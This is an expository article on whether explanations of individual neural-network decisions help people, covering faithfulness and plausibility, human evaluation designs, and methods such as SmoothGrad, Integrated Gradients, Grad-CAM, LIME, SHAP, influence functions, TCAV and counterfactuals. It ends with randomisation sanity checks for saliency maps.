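# Whether explanations of neural network decisions help people understand why models succeed or fail on particular inputs

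## What it means to explain one decision, and how usefulness is tested

Programmers don't write a neural network line by line but train it on many examples, adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the right answers. The network can be accurate without its users having a readable reason for any particular output. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed ways to attach an explanation to a single answer, such as a heat map over an image, a similar case from the training data, or a paragraph of text. They intend these explanations to help people understand when the network will succeed and when it will fail, but only experiments with people can show whether the explanations do help.

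Chest X-rays supply a concrete case. Technicians often place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, counted pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in about 1 per cent of those from two other institutions. A classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) can exploit that gap, because anything that gives away the hospital also gives a fair guess at the diagnosis. Suppose such a classifier receives the X-ray of a patient who does have pneumonia, and outputs "pneumonia" because of the token. The answer is right, and the reason for it would fail at the next hospital. (This X-ray is an invention. The heat maps that Zech and colleagues published,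 with the token lit up, belong to a separate network that they trained to name the hospital.)

A faithful heat map of this decision would highlight the corner of the image and leave the lungs dark. The reader would see where the evidence was but would have to work out what in the corner mattered and why it was associated with pneumonia. Someone who does not know that pneumonia rates differ between hospitals might mistake the bright corner for a glitch.

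A similar training image would be another Mount Sinai X-ray labeled "pneumonia". Both images contain the token, but both probably also show clouded lungs, so a doctor will naturally compare the lungs. A text explanation might read "clouding in the lower right lung suggests pneumonia". That is medically sound but wrong about how this classifier made its decision, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the wording.

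### Kinds of explanation

Feature attributions give every part of the input (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a score for its contribution to the answer. The scores can be drawn as colour over the input to make a heat map, or saliency map. Explanations by example show a training case, or a typical case known as a prototype, that the network treats as similar to the current input. Concept explanations score things people have words for rather than single pixels, such as fluid in the lung. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that gets a different answer. Written explanations come from a separate text generator or, with language models, from the model itself.

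These are different sorts of claim, as an example from Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) shows. A network had classified this film review as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." LIME, a feature-attribution method, gave tiny weights to five words. A rule-finding method returned "bittersweet" as a condition under which the positive classification would very probably hold. The counterfactual was "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the network classified as negative. The prototype was a sentence from another review, praising a first-time director, with no important words marked.

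All of these concern one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish such local explanations from global ones, which describe the patterns a model follows in general. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for that decision, while a scientist studying galaxy formation or an auditor looking for bias wants the general pattern. An accurate local explanation can still mislead anyone who generalises from it; for example, the next X-ray may have no token in it.

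Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a method produces them after the decision, for a model that was not designed to be readable. Some networks, including Hase and Bansal's prototype model, compute their answer and their explanation together. These explanations can also be inaccurate, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise readers to check any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

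### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish two properties that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces people.

The X-ray example can illustrate all four combinations of faithfulness and plausibility. If a network reads the lungs, a heat map that colours the clouded patch is both faithful and plausible. For the classifier that uses the token, the heat map with the bright corner is faithful but implausible. A radiologist may dismiss it as a software fault, although it is the most useful picture she could get. The sentence about the lower right lung is plausible but unfaithful. A heat map that scatters colour over the empty background when the classifier used the token is neither faithful nor plausible.

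A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst of these when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Text generators that learn from human-written explanations carry this risk because their training rewards explanations that resemble what a person would write, which does not guarantee that they are faithful.

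People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not settle the question either, as an invented case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. A text classifier comes with a heat map that highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they follow those answers and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights show how the classifier reached its answer. An experiment in which users improve is therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful.

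Strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what a large network computes, so a careful search can nearly always find an input for which the explanation does not match the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and regions of the input, instead of classifying it as either faithful or unfaithful.

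### From the model to the decision

An explanation affects what someone does through a chain that runs from the model to the explanation, then to the reader and finally to the decision. Any one of these can fail even when the other three work.

The model may rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A perfectly faithful explanation will then describe a bad reason. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe such an explanation as right about the model but wrong about the task. It helps only a reader who knows the task well enough to see the flaw. An explanation may also misdescribe the model.

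People may misread an explanation even when it is faithful. Baer and colleagues showed participants curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured region marked that stretch. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct colouring, six later described only the coloured regions, not the curve underneath.

A person may understand a model better after seeing an explanation and still make the same decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one scores a fixed value ε between 0 and 1. If the physician puts the probability of disease at p, the expected score of a biopsy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the biopsy is the better choice whenever p exceeds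 ε. If ε is 0.5 and an explanation raises the physician's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, the biopsy was already the better choice and the decision stays the same.

They also prove a result that sounds damning at first. A post hoc explanation is computed from the input and the model's answer, so it contains no information that those two lack. Writing R for the best expected score an ideal reasoner could achieve with given information,

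R(input, answer, explanation) = R(input, answer).

An ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation, but an explanation can still help people notice what they would otherwise overlook in an X-ray, for example. Researchers therefore have to measure the benefit by testing people. The results so far are discouraging. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which gave people explanations. It found no significant improvement in decision quality from the explanations.

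### Tests for each link

Researchers use five main kinds of test, which differ in what the person gets to see and has to do.

| Test | What the person sees | What the person does | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational check | No person takes part | Software deletes the highlighted parts, for example, and records whether the answer changes | Explanation |
| Forward simulation | An input, with its explanation or after a study of explained examples | Predicts the model's answer | Reader |
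| Counterfactual simulation | An input, the model's answer, the explanation and a changed version of the input | Predicts the answer to the changed version | Reader |
| Judging correctness | An input, the model's answer and the explanation | Says whether the answer is right | Reader |
| Deciding with advice | The same, offered as advice | Makes the decision, free to ignore the model | Decision |

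Simulation tests are easy to design badly. Many explanations reveal the model's answer, so a participant can copy it without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal's display of LIME, for example, included the model's predicted probability. In their forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs again. The simulation gain is their accuracy in the second round minus their accuracy in the first.

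A second problem is that people can predict an accurate model's outputs without understanding the model, by working out the correct answers themselves. The film-review network was right on about 81 per cent of its test reviews, so a participant who read every review correctly would also have predicted the network's output about 81 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal removed this advantage by choosing inputs so that the model was right on half of them, which reduces the strategy's accuracy to 50 per cent.

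For counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people say what must change in an input to produce a different answer. Hase and Bansal instead gave people the changed input and had them predict the answer, which is easier to run at scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term the same way and applies the test to language models. In one of Hase and Bansal's items, the sentence about the bittersweet film was changed to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network's answer switched to negative. After participants had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions were right, about chance level. This was because the rule that "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive answer did not apply to the new sentence, which lacked the word, and LIME's tiny weights did not indicate that changing those words would flip the result.

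### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels by how close they are to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the actual task. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether explanations help them find more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline for these tests. Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks, often with lay participants because they are cheaper and easier to recruit. Both simulation tests belong at this level, as does asking which of two explanations is better. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores a formal property, such as faithfulness or brevity, as a proxy for quality. It makes most sense after human experiments have validated the proxy. Most machine learning work nonetheless relies on this kind of evaluation,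 as Baer and colleagues note, and user studies are comparatively rare.

Results from a simplified task may not carry over to a real one. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals while a simulated AI, right 75 per cent of the time, judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. In one experiment, participants knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's judgement. In the other, they made the judgement themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation. The explanations were either four similar plates or a list of recognised ingredients. Participants predicting the AI's judgement preferred and trusted the similar plates more, while those making their own preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. This is probably because the prediction task forces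 participants to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it.

### Why ratings do not measure understanding

In the meals experiment, when people made their own decisions, they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates but still preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer mistakes with them.

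Ratings of satisfaction or trust measure plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did", and compared the ratings with success at counterfactual simulation. On film reviews, a rise from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This wide interval is compatible with a modest link, but it doesn't justify using ratings in place of a test. People can also feel they understand a system that they can barely predict. In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, the group given the least correct explanations predicted the AI correctly 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, yet 37 per cent of that group agreed that they understood how it worked.

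*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found that presentation alone can affect how predictable a system seems. Participants saw the same word scores as heat maps or bar charts, for a simple classifier whose explanations were faithful by design. Heat maps made the system seem more predictable, but the study found no effect of format on how often participants predicted it correctly. When the researchers added randomness to the system, participants made fewer correct predictions but did not find it less predictable. Once the analysis allowed for other factors, participants who found the system more predictable did predict it somewhat better. However, participants who trusted the system more predicted it less well.

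## How explanations of single decisions are computed

Heat maps from different methods look similar, but the methods compute different quantities and, as Baer and colleagues point out, can disagree with one another. A classifier computes a score for each category, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and outputs the category with the highest score. Most of the methods start from these scores, and a feature attribution explains one of them. Gradient methods compute the attribution with derivatives, which requires access to the inside of the network. Perturbation methods change the input and record how the score changes, so they do not need that access.

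### The input gradient and SmoothGrad

Suppose someone makes one pixel of an X-ray very slightly brighter and the score for "pneumonia" rises a little. The change in the score divided by the change in brightness is, in the limit of tiny changes, the derivative for that pixel. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all pixels. Writing S_c(x) for the score of class c on image x, the map is

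M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x.

Software computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass through the network, using backpropagation, the procedure also used to train it. The brightest pixels in the resulting picture are those where a tiny change would affect the score most.

These maps are usually speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two reasons for this: the scattered pixels might really matter to the network, or the derivatives might fluctuate so fast that their exact values mean little. They followed the derivatives for one pixel while shifting the whole image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives changed a great deal along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat this n times and average:

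M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise).

SmoothGrad worked well with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed the results little. The noise can push pixels outside the valid range. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as keeping every copy inside that range, but *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that the usual way of setting the noise does not, and puts the resulting error at up to 12.6 per cent.

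Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient, with the highlights on the object rather than the background. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

How a map is displayed also affects what the reader sees. A white ball on a dark background gives positive derivatives where a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, so many maps show only the absolute value of each derivative. A few pixels have such extreme values that the rest of the map would look black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile. Some methods multiply the derivatives by the image, which sharpens the map, but the sharp edges may then come from the photograph rather than the network.

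### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates a more basic fault in the plain gradient, using a network with one input. The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero because a tiny change in x doesn't change the output, so x gets no credit even though only x could have raised the output. Similarly, a clouded lung can get no credit when it is so clearly clouded that slightly more clouding would not raise the score.

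Integrated Gradients avoids this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient at each step, averages these gradients, and multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. For pixel i,

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

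where F is the network's score and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, which is the entire change in the output.

The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the total and use more steps if it is too far from this difference. They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They display each photograph in grey, with green marking pixels that raised the score and red marking pixels that lowered it. The lesions had green edges and red interiors, which the researchers took as a sign that the network concentrates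 on the boundary.

The choice of baseline can change which parts of an image get credit. A pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero, however heavily the network depends on it, because the first factor in the formula is zero. If the image shows a black ball on a white background, a black baseline gives the ball no credit, while a white baseline gives the ball all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition but acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also convey no signal. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls the selection of a baseline an open research question.

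Mathematical arguments do not settle the choice of baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for integrated gradients from axioms, such as the requirement that two features with identical roles and values get identical scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four new results that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods, but the methods in that class all take a baseline as given.

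### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Many units in an image network are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In the ordinary backward pass, the derivative stops at any ReLU that received a negative number. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also stopped every negative derivative, and called the method Guided Backpropagation. This removes the signal from units that lowered the activation being explained. The pictures are much sharper than plain gradient maps, but as Springenberg and colleagues say, the method no longer computes a true gradient.

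A sharp map may not be specific to the answer it is meant to explain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used Guided Backpropagation to explain a network's scores for "boxer" and "tiger cat" on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The two maps were nearly identical, so the one for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog.

Their own method, Grad-CAM, gives up detail to fix this. It works on convolutional networks, which slide many small pattern detectors over the image. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records where its pattern is present. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are closest to whole parts of objects. It first computes a weight for each map k by averaging the gradient of the class score y^c over the Z cells of the grid:

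α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij.

It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k).

In an invented example, one map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.6 for "tiger cat", and another responds to a dog's muzzle and has a weight of −0.3. A cell over the cat's head with activations 2 and 0 scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and is highlighted. A cell over the dog's face with activations 0 and 3 scores −0.3 × 3 = −0.9, which is set to zero.

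In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the grid had only 14 × 14 cells. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so the reader sees a soft blob over the cat. The blob leaves out whatever counted against the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues note that it also does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they multiplied it by the Guided Backpropagation map. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes within the region of the cat.

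### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any classifier because it uses only inputs and outputs. A complicated model may behave simply near a single input, so LIME fits a simple model to that neighbourhood and uses it to approximate the complicated one there.

For an image, the software first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, known as superpixels. It makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the network on all of them. For text it deletes words instead. It then fits a linear model g, which gives each patch a weight and predicts the network's score by adding up the weights of the patches that are present. The fit minimises

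L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the network's score for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that says which patches the copy retains. The factor π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes a copy count less the further it is from the original x, with D measuring the distance and σ setting the size of the neighbourhood. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short; Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten patches for photographs.

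"Why Should I Trust You?" opens with the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The doctor sees a short list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. For an image, the reader typically sees the patches that favoured the answer, with everything else in grey.

Some behaviour cannot be explained by weighting patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", where no patch is responsible because the tint covers the whole image. A straight-line fit can also be poor if the model's score curves sharply even close to the input, though the software can measure how good the fit is and show this to the user. The copies are random, so a second run may return different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that fitting a LIME explanation involves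 several sources of uncertainty. Sundararajan and colleagues add that all the copies may lie where the score is flat, and then LIME misses an important feature just as the plain gradient does.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights depend on choices such as the distance measure and σ, which its users set by rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced these choices with Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff.

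A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it changes the model's score when it is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. In an invented example, a classifier scores a photograph of a wolf in snow using two features, the snow and the snout. The score for "wolf" is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.7 with only the snow, 0.4 with only the snout and 0.9 with both. If the snow is added first, it raises the score by 0.5, and the snout then raises it by 0.2. If the snout is added first, it raises the score by 0.2, and the snow then raises it by 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for the snow and 0.2 for the snout, which add up to the whole change of 0.7.

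The order makes no difference in this case, but it often does. Suppose the score stayed at 0.2 with either feature alone and reached 0.9 only with both. Whichever feature came second would get the full 0.7 and the first would get nothing, so after averaging each receives 0.35. For a set F of features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs over every group of features that does not include i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to that group, and the first is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before i.

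Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have three properties at once. The scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

A network usually cannot run with a feature missing, however, so someone has to define f(S). SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, defines it as the model's expected score given only the features in S. The explanation therefore starts from the model's average output and shows how much each feature moves the score up or down to reach the actual score for that input. To estimate the expected score, software commonly fills in the missing features with values from other cases, as though the features were independent. This can produce impossible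 inputs, such as the medical record of a pregnant six-year-old. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that combinations unlike anything in the training data could distort the attributions.

The number of possible groups of features doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP instead samples groups and fits a linear model, as LIME does, but weights the samples so that the model's coefficients estimate the Shapley values. It gives the most weight to copies of the input that keep almost all or almost none of the features, whereas LIME gives the most weight only to copies close to the original.

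Even well-founded methods can divide credit for the same output differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from their baselines. The researchers call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

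### Similar and influential training examples

The simplest explanations by example show the training case closest to the current input, along with its label. Software finds this case by measuring the distance between the input and every training case, using either the raw pixels or the network's internal activations. This is a familiar kind of evidence, but the closest case may have had little effect on what the network learned.

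Influence functions address that effect directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask how the model's error on the current input would change if one training example had never been there. Retraining the network once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the answer. The loss L measures how wrong the model is on a case, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average loss over n examples. Removing example z changes the loss on the test case by approximately

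(1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The two gradients (∇L) describe how the loss on each case changes with the parameters, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If changing the parameters to reduce the loss on z also reduces the loss on the other case, removing z makes the error on that case larger, so z was helpful. The reader gets a ranked list of training examples. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to text and gives a training sentence a positive score if removing it should lower the model's confidence in its answer.

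Influential training examples need not resemble the input. Koh and Liang trained the top layer of an image network to separate dogs from fish, and some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise a clownfish were of dogs. An explanation that shows these dogs may correctly reflect the training but still puzzle a reader who expects to see a similar fish.

Koh and Liang also tested a simpler model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, which left four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children. For one misjudged child, each of the four children left in the training data influenced the prediction 30 to 40 times as much as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients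 than the one that marked a patient as a child.

The formula assumes that training has found the single best setting of the parameters, which rarely happens with neural networks. In a small network that had not finished training, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects of removing examples. The estimate is less reliable for groups of examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) explains that removing many examples can move the parameters too far for the estimate to hold. This could affect an estimate of how all the Mount Sinai X-rays together influenced a classifier.

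### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, scores concepts that the user defines with a set of examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method and stresses that the concepts need not have been specified when the network was trained.

To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The software runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. It then fits a linear boundary between the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector. The software then takes many photographs of zebras and computes whether moving each photograph's activations slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. If it would for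 87 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.87. The user repeats the procedure with random sets in place of the striped pictures to see whether chance alone could produce such a score.

The reader sees a bar for each concept, which is easier to interpret than coloured pixels. But the bar describes the class "zebra", so it does not explain why the network gave its answer for a particular photograph. TCAV also tests only the concepts that someone supplies. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) advise in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that a user checking for a spurious cue must know the cue beforehand and test it against the class it accompanies. For the pneumonia classifier, somebody would have to suspect the metal token and collect pictures of it.

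### Counterfactual inputs

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the input x* closest to the original x that gets another answer:

minimise distance(x, x*) such that the model's answer to x* differs from its answer to x.

For a loan application, the software can adjust the numbers step by step until the decision flips. For text, it can swap words and rerun the model after each swap. For images, a second network often generates a realistic altered picture. The reader sees the original next to the altered version, as with the "bittersweet" and "sappy" film reviews.

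If the software has run the model on x*, the explanation is certainly true of that one pair of inputs, but it leaves out other ways to change the answer. A bank's model might approve the same applicant with £4,000 more income or with £2,000 less debt, and a person who sees only the first may conclude that debt was irrelevant. The explanation also depends on the distance measure, because the closest image that changes a classifier's answer may differ from the original by pixel changes too faint to see. Readers can't use such an explanation, so designers restrict the search to realistic changes, and the result then depends partly on what they count as realistic.

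### What an attribution does not say

Even a perfectly faithful attribution lists only locations and amounts, so it doesn't show which property of a highlighted region mattered. If the metal token in an X-ray is highlighted, the network may be responding to the letter on the token, its shape, its brightness or its position in the corner. Which property the network uses affects how it will behave at a hospital that uses the same letter on a different token. To find out, someone would have to alter one property at a time and run the network again.

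A list with one number per feature also doesn't show how the features work together. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses. In the wolf example, the classifier's score is 0.2 with snow alone or the snout alone and 0.9 with both, so each feature receives 0.35. A second classifier that starts at 0.2 and adds 0.35 for each feature it finds would score 0.55 with either one and 0.9 with both, but its Shapley values would also be 0.35 and 0.35.

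The two classifiers give the photograph of the wolf in snow the same score and the same explanation. On the next photograph, which shows a wolf on bare ground, the first classifier gives a score of 0.2 and the second gives 0.55. If a score above 0.5 means "wolf", only the second is correct. Someone who had studied only the explanation of the first photograph could not predict whether a given classifier would be correct on the second.

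## How a plausible explanation can misdescribe the model

The explanation that the two wolf classifiers share is at least accurate for both. Other heat maps may be unfaithful to the model, and readers cannot tell by looking, so researchers have developed automated tests that need no human participants. Most of these tests change something that should matter, such as the network, its training labels or the image, and record what happens.

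### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heat map explaining a network's answers should change a great deal if random numbers replace the network's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain everything the network has learned, so a network with random weights can no longer recognise anything.

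The software computes a heat map with the trained network. It then puts random weights in the top layer, which produces the class scores, and recomputes the map for the same image. It continues down the network in this way until no trained weights are left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. A second version of the test scrambles one layer at a time and leaves the others intact.

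Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even when every weight was random. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, Guided Backpropagation still produced a crisp image of the bird, although the network could no longer recognise one.

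In the Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of the junco was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But when the signs were included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled. The scrambling had therefore changed which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but a display of absolute values hides this. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in which a bird is still visible after several rounds of scrambling. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the image.

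Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined eight methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. For all of them except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers.

They also explained why this happens. Several of the rules pass back only positive amounts of relevance, and mixing these amounts repeatedly shrinks the differences between them. In an invented example, all the relevance for "cat" starts at one unit and all the relevance for "dog" at another. At each layer, a unit keeps 60 per cent of its relevance and gives 40 per cent to the other. After three layers, the split is 50.4 to 49.6 for "cat" and 49.6 to 50.4 for "dog", so the two maps are nearly the same. In a real case from Sixt and colleagues, one version of LRP gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. The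 last layer determines whether the model chooses the cat or the dog, so a map that does not depend on this layer cannot explain the choice.

Guided Backpropagation instead fails because it discards negative derivatives at every ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who concluded that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

### Scrambling the labels

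In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffle the labels among the training images instead of changing the weights, so a handwritten 3 may be labelled "7". They then train a network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of these labels. The network does no better than chance on new images because there was no pattern to learn. If its heat maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps cannot be showing how the images relate to the labels.

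Maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten 0 also changed visibly, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients map kept the shape of the digit too, although many of the signs changed. An analyst who saw only these last two maps could easily mistake them for explanations of a working network.

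### Why an edge map looks convincing

An edge detector is a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some heat maps, especially those produced by Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why a map of derivatives can show an image's edges even when the network's weights are random. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative of this sum with respect to a pixel depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a patch of plain sky, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative and the map is flat. Along the outline of a bird, some are active and others are not, so the derivatives differ from those of the surrounding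 pixels and the outline is visible in the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the image carry the image's own edges into the explanation. A handwritten digit on a background of zeros stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

People find these maps convincing because they usually outline the object that a good network should use. Someone who sees a bird outlined above the label "junco" sees the same reason they would have given for the label, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can lead to confirmation bias. An edge map of the pneumonia X-ray would outline the ribs, the lungs and the metal token, whichever of them the classifier used, and a doctor would probably look at the lungs.

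### Objections to the randomisation tests

A heat map that stays the same after the network's weights are scrambled may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network uses it and a network with random weights may respond to it too. The correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, and we could not judge the method that drew them by their similarity.

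Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. They added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that belonged to a particular group of categories. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient, highlighting the relevant object in their examples and producing maps that looked different from those of untrained networks.

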